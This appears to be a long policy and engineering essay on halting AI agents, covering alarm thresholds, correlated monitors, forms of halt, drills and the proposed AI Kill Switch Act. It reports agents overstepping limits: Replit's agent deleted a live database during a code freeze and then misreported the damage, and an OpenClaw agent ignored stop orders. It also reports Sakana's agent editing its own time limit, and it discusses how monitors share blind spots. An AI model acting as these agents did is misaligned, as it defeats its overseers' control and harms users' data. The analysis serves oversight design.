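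If a halt would prevent a $2 million loss, a $40,000 pause is worthwhile once the probability of that loss without a halt exceeds 2 percent, while a $1 million shutdown requires a probability above 50 percent.

| Evidence | p | p × L | $40,000 pause | $1 million shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second monitor | 9% | $174,000 | Justified | Not justified |
| Two independent alarms | 90% | $1.8 million | Justified | Justified |
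| One alarm, second monitor silent | 0.5% | $10,000 | Not justified | Not justified |

Two alarms make the shutdown better than doing nothing, but not necessarily better than the pause. If pausing would avoid the whole loss, the duty officer should choose the pause and save the other $960,000.

The lone alarm in the last row is much less convincing because a second working monitor would probably have detected a real fault too. This suggests that the duty officer should pause the agent at the first alarm, check the second monitor, and then either restart the agent or consider a stronger measure. If the second reading is available immediately, she may not need to pause the agent.

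Requiring two alarms for every halt would be a mistake. If two independent monitors each detect 95 percent of faults, both will detect the same fault only about 90 percent of the time, so requiring both alarms misses about twice as many faults as relying on one. That may be acceptable for a shutdown that costs $1 million, but not for a cheap pause.

I wouldn't trust the exact percentages in a real case, particularly for a new agent whose fault rate nobody knows. If faults occurred in 1 of 10,000 hours instead of 1 of 1,000, p would be about 0.9 percent after one alarm, which would no longer justify the pause. After two alarms it would be about 47 percent, which would fall just short of justifying the shutdown. A drafter should try several fault rates and be wary of any trigger that works for only one.

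L is also hard to estimate, and companies have a reason to set it too low. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that counts only its own losses will routinely leave such harm to outsiders out of L. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have sacrificed little, so even a small chance of serious harm to outsiders could have been enough to justify it.

L also shrinks as time passes. A halt prevents less loss once the agent has emailed half the customers, so spending an hour to raise p from 9 to 90 percent may do more harm than good.

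The single monitor in the example would raise an alarm about every 91 hours, and more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Pausing for every alarm would cost about $44 million over 100,000 hours and could avoid $190 million of losses, so the company should pause each time. But after ten false alarms in a row, a person may well ignore the next one. This is a good reason to have the monitor pause the agents automatically and let the duty officer decide what happens next.

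### When two monitors share a flaw

The 90 percent figure depends on the monitors making errors independently. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and reads the same log, it will raise the alarm whenever the first does. The second alarm then adds no evidence, so the chance of a real fault is still 9 percent, and a $1 million shutdown would avoid an expected loss of only $174,000.

Even monitors much less alike than this can cause trouble. If the monitors are independent, only 1 percent of the first one's false alarms overlap with false alarms from the second. If half of them overlapped, p would be about 15 percent after two alarms, assuming the monitors still detected real faults independently. The shutdown stops being worthwhile once the overlap exceeds about 9 percent.

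Monitors that share a flaw can also miss the same fault. If each monitor misses 1 fault in 20, two independent monitors would both miss only 1 in 400, but two with the same blind spot would both miss 1 in 20. The duty officer would then be reassured when the second monitor raised no alarm, even though it misses the same faults as the first.

Such flaws can be hard to spot in a company's description of its monitors. Two monitors that run on the same AI model may misinterpret the same message, and even two that run on different models could both be wrong if they rely on the same falsified log. Separate devices can share a flaw too, as the paired temperature sensors on Challenger's centre engine did. A person who has only read the first monitor's alert isn't a second source of evidence.

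Monitors that measure different things are more likely to fail separately. One could read the agent's written reasoning while another counts deletions at the database, using records that the agent cannot edit. The company can check how independent the monitors are by counting how often they raise false alarms together. In 10,000 fault-free hours, each monitor in the example would raise about 100 false alarms. If the monitors were independent, both would raise one in the same hour about once. If that happened ten times, about 10 percent of each monitor's false alarms would overlap, and two alarms would no longer justify the $1 million shutdown. One agent would take more than a year to run for 10,000 hours, but a company with 100 copies would have the data in just over four days. It would still need to plant faults, as Apollo's simulation supervisors did, to find out whether both monitors miss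 the same ones.

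## Choosing a form of halt and making it work

A duty officer needs several ways to stop an agent if her halts may go no further than the danger requires. If she can only cut the power, she must either let a questionable agent keep running or do far more damage than her doubts justify. Her controls also have to work. In 2025 and 2026, two users reported that their agents had deleted data despite plain instructions not to act.

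### Six forms of halt

The table applies six forms of halt, from the mildest to the most forceful, to the agent that removes duplicate customer records.

| Form of halt | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Most of the agent's actions per minute | The agent, which may repeat its mistake more slowly | Deadlines |
| Pause | New actions | Commands the agent has already sent | Jobs that are waiting for the agent |
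| Withdraw credentials | Access to the systems those credentials open | The agent, and sometimes connections it has already opened | Other programs that use the same credentials |
| Cut network access | Contact with anything outside the agent's machine | Work on that machine, and anything the agent has set up elsewhere | Transfers in progress, remote monitoring and remote repair |
| Stop the model | All further decisions by the agent | Programs the agent has started | Unfinished work, and other users of the same running model |
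| Cut power | Everything on the affected machines | Copies on other machines | Unsaved data, logs and unrelated services |

A throttle suits weak evidence, because a healthy agent can still do some useful work while the duty officer investigates. A pause is more disruptive, but under the halting threshold either can be worthwhile on evidence too weak to justify a shutdown.

Withdrawing credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into a system, can be more precise. The engineer could remove the agent's permission to delete records but let it keep reading them, then see which ones it tries to delete. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* places this kind of control outside the model's reasoning and the software that runs the agent, so the agent cannot ignore or disable it. The article also warns that containing an agent rapidly can disrupt legitimate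 work.

A more forceful halt does not always do everything a milder one does. Suppose the agent has scheduled a program to delete more duplicates every night. Stopping the model would leave that program in place, but withdrawing the program's credentials would make it fail. Cutting network access would stop the agent's emails, but if the customer database is on the same machine, the deletions could continue. The engineer may have to combine two measures, and should probably withdraw the credentials before stopping the model so that nothing the agent has left behind can reach the database.

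*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes a US bill with a shorter scale of responses, under which developers would throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

### Who controls each halt

The engineer may have the authority to order all six halts but the technical means to carry out only one or two. In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, which addresses this problem. The paper sorts halts by intervention level, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people or organisations with technical control over a halt. An owner may be neither the AI's developer nor the company using it.

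Actions at each level can also be narrow or broad. An owner can block a single address or disconnect many at the network level, and disconnect one chip or an entire data centre at the infrastructure level. A more forceful halt is therefore not always broader. Cutting power to one chip might affect a single customer, while the milder step of withdrawing a password that forty programs share could stop half a company's work.

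At the company with the vanishing records, the engineer might control the pause, and a colleague in security might control the database credentials. If the agent runs on rented computers, a cloud provider controls the network connection and the power, and the model's developer may control the model. The engineer can order the pause and the withdrawal of credentials, but can only ask the provider and the developer to act, much as the flight director could only ask for an abort. A company that wants a prompt answer at night needs a contract that specifies whom to call and how quickly they must respond.

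Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that anyone ordering a halt may have to answer: where the incident comes from, which halt or combination of halts would end it with the least disruption, who owns that halt and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The duty officer will not have time to research all this during an incident, but the company could put most of the answers on a single page beforehand, with a row for each agent.

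The right combination also depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking network addresses or restricting access to the model might stop a malicious user of a commercial system. If an agent has escaped containment without its operator knowing, several owners may have to coordinate broader halts.

*What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, Scientific American, September 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who holds a similar view. He thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but a worldwide one would be nearly impossible. He expects local measures to be enough for incidents like those seen so far. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

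*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes controls in data centres, including kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips. These could reach an agent whose operator has lost track of it, but they could also disrupt unrelated work in the same building.

### Keep-alive signals

Most halts fail if the order does not get through. To avoid this, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre should run only while it received a keep-alive signal. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said. To halt the system, the holder of the power would stop sending the message.

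Under this design, an agent that loses contact with its operator would halt, whereas normally it would carry on. The agent therefore could not avoid a halt by blocking messages. It might still avoid one by forging the signal, so the chip would need a secure way to check who had sent it.

The disadvantage is that an ordinary communications fault would also stop the system. A chip that needs a message every minute needs 525,600 a year. If 1 in 100,000 messages were lost, each chip would stop about five times a year. A job that needed 1,000 chips to work together would stop about 14 times a day, assuming the losses were independent.

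The designer could let the chip run until three messages in a row failed to arrive. Isolated losses would then almost never stop it, but a deliberate halt could take up to three minutes. A long outage at the sender would still stop every chip that relied on it, including any that a hospital was using.

A company cannot redesign the chips it rents, but it can give its agents credentials that expire after a few minutes unless a separate system renews them. If the company's monitoring fails, the agents lose access instead of continuing to work unwatched. They could still do harm that requires no credentials.

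### When stopping is more dangerous

Apollo's guideline for the lunar module's powered descent was to prefer an abort in the first five minutes and a landing after that, so its planners did not assume that stopping was always safer.

The guideline also required a more serious fault to justify an abort after the first five minutes. Kranz and Covington explain that until then the crew needed working backups for critical systems to continue, so losing a backup could be enough to end the descent. An early abort also let the crew keep the descent stage, with its oxygen, water and batteries, in case the rendezvous in orbit took a long time. After five minutes, losing a backup was no longer enough to justify an abort.

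Factories face a similar choice. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest under control, then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

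The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, so a heavy blade that depends on an electric brake will keep spinning for longer than it would under category 1. The designer has to work out in advance which category leaves people in less danger.

Cutting an agent's power is close to a category 0 stop. Letting it finish a single database change before withdrawing its credentials resembles category 1, and pausing it after that change resembles category 2. The difference matters if, for example, an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one. It works in batches of 1,000, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. If the duty officer stops it after 400 batches, the new database holds 400,000 records and the old one holds 600,000. No record is missing, but a website that reads only one database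 will fail to find many customers.

The company could avoid most of this by planning the work differently. The agent would first copy all the records, the company would then switch the website to the new database, and the agent would delete the originals only after the switch had worked. Before the switch, the old database is complete, so a halt does little more than delay the work. After the switch, customers start placing orders in the new database, and going back to the old one would lose those orders unless someone copied them across. Finishing the job is then usually the better choice. The switch is like the five-minute mark in the lunar descent, and the company can write different defaults for before and after it.

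The company also has to decide who or what finishes the migration. Apollo's planners could let a crew continue to the surface because they trusted the astronauts, and the likely fault was in the equipment. If the agent itself is faulty, letting it finish means continuing to trust it. It is better to have a fixed program, tested beforehand and with its own credentials, that can complete or reverse the migration while the agent is idle. Without one, the duty officer has to weigh the risk of leaving the migration half-finished against the risk of what the agent might do next. If the agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, she should stop it at once, even if that leaves the migration half-finished.

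### How much happens before a halt

Suppose 200 agents start making the same mistake at the same moment, and each takes one irreversible action every 10 seconds, such as sending an email to a customer. Together they take 20 such actions a second. If a monitor takes 60 seconds to detect the fault, a person takes 90 seconds to decide, and the order takes 30 seconds to reach the agents, they will take 3,600 irreversible actions in those 180 seconds. If the monitor instead pauses them automatically 2 seconds after detection, they will take 1,240 in 62 seconds.

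| Arrangement | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|
| A person halts the agents | 3,600 |
| A person halts them, and detection takes 30 seconds instead of 60 | 3,000 |
| The monitor throttles them to a tenth of their speed, then a person halts them | 1,476 |
| The monitor pauses them | 1,240 |
| The monitor pauses them, and detection takes 30 seconds | 640 |

An automatic pause removes nearly all of the delay after detection, so 1,200 of the remaining 1,240 actions happen before the monitor detects the problem. A company that has one will therefore gain very little from shortening the chain of command, and needs faster detection or agents that take fewer irreversible actions.

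The automatic throttle does almost as well as the pause here. It would be a good choice where false alarms are common, since healthy agents would keep a tenth of their output while the duty officer investigated. But a throttled agent can still take a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, so the throttle suits harm that builds up gradually.

The company could also hold every irreversible action in a queue for four minutes before carrying it out. In this example, even the slow human halt would then arrive in time to cancel everything, provided the agents could not edit the queue. Every email would go out four minutes late, though, even on days when nothing went wrong. That delay matters little for a newsletter, but it might be too long for an agent that blocks fraudulent payments.

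An automatic pause also makes the duty officer's job easier. She no longer has to decide within 90 seconds while the damage grows, and can take a few minutes to find out whether the agents should stay paused.

### Replit and the code freeze

These calculations assume that agents stop when the order reaches them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

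SaaStr says its team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. The agent also had direct access to the live data because, unknown to the team, the app used one database for both development and real customers.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. This case is a good reason for a company that has just halted an agent to check the backups rather than ask the agent what it did and whether the damage is permanent.

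Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Production databases* confirms that a published app now has its own database, separate from the development one. This protects live data much better than another warning would, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

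The story comes largely from one side, because SaaStr was the customer harmed and Lemkin published most of the details. But Masad publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and that this should never have been possible.

### OpenClaw and the message to stop

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave a more direct order in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a small computer at home. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

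Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software made room by shortening the earlier conversation, a step called compaction. Yue said this removed her instruction to wait.

The screenshot she posted, as Willison describes it, shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

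It is unclear how much email she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. Both accounts are based on Yue's report. Either way, the agent kept working after three orders that any person would have understood.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases as stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes do not mention Yue, though the timing and wording suggest a connection. All three of her messages are now listed as stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

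The list is an improvement because the software around the model recognises the phrase and ends the run without leaving the decision to the model. However, the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so by default the software passes it to the model as guidance for the work in progress. A frightened person is quite likely to write a sentence like that, so a large button marked "stop" would be more reliable.

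Ending the run may not end everything the agent has started. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to shut down programs running in the background. That works if the agent cooperates, but a user who has just had to stop it has reason to doubt that it will.

A stop command also has to come from someone authorised to give it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice published a week after Yue's post, reports that unauthorised people could trigger OpenClaw's stop commands. This is a nuisance with a personal email agent but could do serious harm with a hospital's agents. A company should check who sent the order, using a method that still works quickly in an emergency.

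### What a supervisor can notice

Yue knew that she had to intervene because she could see the deletions on her screen. Passi and Singh (2026) found in *The Oversight Fallacy* that failures are often much harder to see. Their study, which the research institute Data & Society published in July, draws on interviews with people who build, use and study agents. It also draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary research tasks.

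In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Another task involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, explained that one programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that switches between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without errors and the graph can still look plausible, so a supervisor would have no reason to pause the agent, however well the pause button worked.

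Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowing what an agent can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time to matter. In the systems they observed, developers had focused on intervention and, to some extent, control. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a useful account of what an agent has done.

More information does not necessarily solve this. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read it. In the 90 seconds that the timing example allows for a decision, she could read about 5 percent of it.

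Ryo's own method was more practical. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the position of both and checked that the lines moved in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The engineer with the customer records could use an equally simple graph, showing the actual number of customers and the number the agent should have left at each hour.

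This study is better evidence of how failures escape notice than of how often they do. The laboratory team mostly examined agents after they had finished, so it did not test whether a person could halt one in time. Passi and Singh did not measure whether supervisors with all four components catch more faults. Still, the fly cases are specific enough to show that a correct-looking result is weak evidence that an agent is working properly.

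An agent may try to interfere with a halt. For example, Sakana AI set time limits on the experiments run by its research agent, The AI Scientist. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The company needed to keep the limit somewhere the agent could not edit.

### Drills and confirmation

A company can find many of these problems by rehearsing halts, as Apollo's teams found unworkable rules in their simulations. The drill should begin with a planted fault that the duty officer does not know about, because a drill that begins with the order to halt tests only the delivery. The organisers should also time detection, decision and delivery separately to see where the delays are. They might find, for example, that the officer spent one minute of a three-minute halt looking for the cloud provider's telephone number.

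Yue's instruction held for weeks on the test inbox but failed on the real one because it was so much larger. A company should therefore rehearse halts with as many agents and as much data as it normally uses, but on copies of the data in case the halt fails. It should also rehearse halting at awkward moments, such as the middle of a migration.

After every halt, in a drill or a real incident, someone has to check that the agents have stopped. Suppose the order works on each agent 99 percent of the time. With 200 agents, the chance that all of them stop is only about 13 percent if the failures are independent, and on average two will carry on. If those two each took one irreversible action every 10 seconds, they would take 720 in an hour. For a 95 percent chance of stopping all 200, the order would have to work on each agent about 99.97 percent of the time.

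The duty officer therefore needs a complete list of running agents to compare with the list of those that have stopped. The list of running agents has to cover every version of the agent, or the company may overlook one, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The officer should also check for new activity in the systems where the agents were working, such as the database or the mail server, because an agent's own report that it has stopped proves little.

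A few successful drills should not make anyone too confident in a halt. Even if it has worked in 30 out of 30 independent drills, its true failure rate could plausibly be almost 10 percent.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A drill can show that a duty officer handles one fault well, but on an ordinary night she may face several alarms. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give supervisors dedicated time, training and staff, but do not propose a maximum number of agents per person. A company can estimate that maximum from its own alarms.

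The monitor in the earlier alarm example raises an alarm about once in every 91 hours that an agent runs, so 200 agents would produce about 2.2 alarms an hour. If the duty officer needs 10 minutes to investigate each one, she will spend only about 22 minutes of every hour on alarms. But if the alarms come at random times, more than a third of them will arrive while she is still busy with another. To keep that share below 10 percent, she could supervise no more than about 54 agents. With about 550 agents, alarms would fill her entire shift.

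The limit can be higher if the monitor pauses an agent automatically at each alarm, since a delay then mostly just leaves the agent idle. It should be lower if the duty officer has other work, or if a typical investigation takes longer than 10 minutes. A company should time real investigations before choosing a limit, and agents that other agents start should count toward it.

No limit of this kind helps much when a fault affects every copy of a model at once. Two hundred alarms in the same minute would overwhelm a supervisor who could handle them over several days. She needs a single control that pauses the whole group, and practice using it.

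## Limits on the power: review, restart and government orders

After a duty officer pauses a group of agents, someone has to decide whether to restart them. Apollo's rules offer little guidance on this, since they set no time limit on a single use of the flight director's discretion. An agent could stay halted for months because nobody wants to be blamed for restarting it, or be restarted after ten minutes because a manager has a deadline.

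### How long a halt should last

Suppose two independent alarms go off for the agent that removes duplicate customer records, so the chance of a real fault is about 90 percent, and the duty officer pauses the agent. The fault would cost $2 million if the agent kept running, and each day of the pause costs $40,000 in lost work. During the pause, engineers look for the fault and repair what they find.

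| Day of the pause | Chance of the loss if the agent restarts that evening | Expected loss removed by the day's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1.4 million |
| 2 | 5% | $300,000 |
| 3 | 4% | $20,000 |

Each of the first two days of the pause reduces the expected loss by well over the $40,000 it costs, but the third reduces it by less than it costs. If the fourth day looks no better, a longer pause only delays the decision. Restarting now carries an expected loss of $80,000, so the company should restart the agent if its future work is worth more than that, and retire it otherwise.

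If every halt expired after 24 hours, this agent would have restarted with a one in five chance of a $2 million loss. It is safer to limit how long the duty officer can decide alone. After 24 hours, for example, the decision could pass to a reviewer, who must either extend the halt in writing for a stated period or approve a restart. If the reviewer does nothing, the agent stays halted. The company keeps losing $40,000 a day, so its managers have a reason to press the reviewer for a decision.

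This default works less well when a government orders the halt, because the government doesn't bear the loss of the work and may be slow to reconsider.

### Notice, records and review

The draft clause requires the duty officer to inform the head of operations within an hour. The officer should also tell anyone else who could restart the agent, since a colleague who sees only a stalled job may start it again. People who depend on the agent and outsiders it may have harmed also need to know that it has stopped. Hugging Face, for example, did not yet know whose agents were responsible for the July attack when it published its account.

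The duty officer should save the agent's instructions, its logs, and a list of the programs it has started and the credentials it has used, before cutting the power if the danger allows. She should also write down her reasons straight away, even in one sentence, because people remember their reasons differently once they know how things turned out.

The reviewer should judge the decision on the evidence the duty officer had at the time. In the earlier alarm example, every pause that caused little disruption would be a correct response to a single alarm, even though most would turn out to be unnecessary. A reviewer who counted the unnecessary pauses as errors would soon teach the duty officer to ignore alarms.

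Decisions not to halt also need review, and they are easier to overlook because nothing visible happens. The company could check a random sample of alarms where the duty officer let the agent keep running. If the officer is wrong in 5 percent of these cases, a sample of 50 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

The reviewer should not manage the agent's work or answer to anyone whose targets depend on that work. In a small company, this may rule out everyone with enough technical knowledge, in which case an outside reviewer on retainer would be worth the money.

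### Who may restart an agent

The power to restart a halted agent need not belong to the person who halted it. If the duty officer pauses an agent and finds within minutes that the alarm was false, she should be able to restart it herself and record why. Having to wait for a reviewer would make every pause more burdensome and discourage her from ordering one. After a real fault, or any halt more disruptive than a pause, the reviewer should decide whether to restart the agent, with advice from the engineers who made the repair.

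The order to restart must also come through a channel that agents cannot use, unlike the message board where one of OpenAI's agents posted "GO".

A company may want to restart a few agents first and watch them. This is sensible for common faults but reveals little about rare ones. If a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 hours of operation, running 20 agents for a day (480 hours) has only about a 38 percent chance of revealing it. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to run for more than six days. Engineers can learn more quickly by using copies of the data to recreate the situation that caused the fault.

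### Reluctance to halt

Everything so far assumes that someone is willing to halt the agent. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a local cutoff technically trivial, doubts this. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," he told Hall, because shutting a system down puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage and disrupts operations. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its evaluation continue is consistent with this, though the staff may instead have misjudged the alert.

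Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues almost the opposite. In a statement published in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), he predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who cannot. He may well be right that customers will pay for an agent that can be shut down reliably. But Vermeer's point is about the shutdown itself, when the company loses money immediately and may never find out what it avoided.

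Mandatory pauses for listed triggers and a promise not to punish good-faith halts would help with this. The duty officer's bonus also should not depend on how long the agent runs. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

### Halting for advantage

A person can also misuse the power by halting agents too readily. One department might halt another's agent to win an argument over budgets. A supplier could threaten to switch off a customer's agents during a price dispute, and the customer might have to give in even if it was in the right.

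The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer may strongly object to a supplier's control over a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

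The developer is often the intervention owner best placed to stop a faulty model, but the same control lets it interfere with a customer who depends on that model. Removing the control would reduce the risk of interference but make a faulty model harder to stop. It is probably better to limit the grounds on which the developer may halt a customer's agents, and to have someone outside both organisations review each use. That might not satisfy a military customer, who could lose a great deal in the hours before a review.

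Governments can misuse their powers too. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's September ruling concerned a separate designation, so neither ruling cancels the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the September case, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

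### Eighteen days without two models

The US government in effect halted two of Anthropic's models before Congress had given anyone a specific power to do so. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled all access to both models late that day (Kahn, 2026).

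Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that an order about foreigners cut off all users because Anthropic, by its own account, had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Anthropic also said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

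The order was therefore much narrower than its effect. An official who had first asked the intervention owner which controls it had would have known this, and could have chosen between a complete halt and a milder measure, such as disabling the models' cybersecurity abilities. The Commerce Department may have known this and gone ahead anyway.

A letter ended the halt on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that a licence was "no longer required". The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had already added more safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day.

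Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt and would require the largest AI companies to be able to carry one out. Lieu's office called the June use of an export law awkward.

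The bill covers companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, would revise both definitions every year. The company with the vanishing customer records is almost certainly too small to be covered, but its agent would stop if the developer of the underlying model received an order.

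Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures when writing the detailed rules. One is switching work that depends on a model to a backup or an earlier version, which could keep a hospital's scheduling going while the newest model is off.

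The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
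- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second kind requires a disaster, while the third and fourth could cover an agent that hides one line of a log. An order requires an incident that has already happened, and the bill uses "credible risk" only for the measures a company must be able to take. Some supporters nevertheless describe the power as preventive. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu that the government could act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". An order could still prevent harm, because concealment or loss of control can come well before any damage.

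Because the triggers are so uneven, much depends on the requirement that an order be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That requirement covers the danger of letting the system run but not the harm that stopping it might do. The bill mentions possible disruption to critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the rules for companies. Legislators could easily add the same consideration to the clause on orders.

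The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its telemetry, which would make the halt reversible and give investigators something to examine. It would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. After the Hugging Face attack, such a check might have found the version of the model that OpenAI's staff overlooked until 29 July.

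The audit would establish whether the company obeyed the order, but nobody would have to review the decision to issue it. The Secretary would send Congress a report covering the incident, the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require it to assess whether the halt worked or what it cost. Freedom of information laws would not apply to nonpublic material that companies submitted, so outsiders might learn very little.

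A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of the order, but would have to obey in the meantime. This is sensible, since an order that any objection could suspend would be useless in an emergency. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for that court, and it gives no right of appeal to a hospital or small business whose agent has stopped.

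The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. That would be severe for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from it takes in over $20 million a day, so ignoring an order to shut everything down could bring in more revenue than the maximum fine. The company would still have to pay its costs and risk its reputation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, but a penalty set as a share of revenue would work better for the largest companies.

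### An order with no end date

The bill does not say when an order expires or who decides that the model may run again. Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March. The company petitions on 3 March and gets no reply, so the petition fails on 8 March. On 20 March its engineers find and repair the fault. It is now too late to petition. The company can still go to court until 30 April, but the court would presumably consider whether the order was lawful when the Secretary made it. After that, the bill gives the company no way to get the order lifted except by persuading the Secretary.

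The Secretary could put an end date in the order, and the proportionality requirement might oblige her to. She could also withdraw the order, as the Commerce Department did in June. But both depend on an official who bears none of the cost of the halt and might face serious criticism if the model caused harm a week after she lifted it.

Automatic expiry could let a dangerous model come back because somebody missed a date, and a company losing millions a day would have every reason to restart it as soon as the order ended. Congress could address most of this risk by having an order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger remains, and by requiring the company to give 48 hours' notice before it restarts the model. It should also let the company petition again whenever it has new evidence. With those changes, the engineers' repair on 20 March would at least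 be considered.

### The exclusion for tests

The four kinds of incident are covered only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers often try to provoke a model into resisting shutdown or hiding what it can do, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less.

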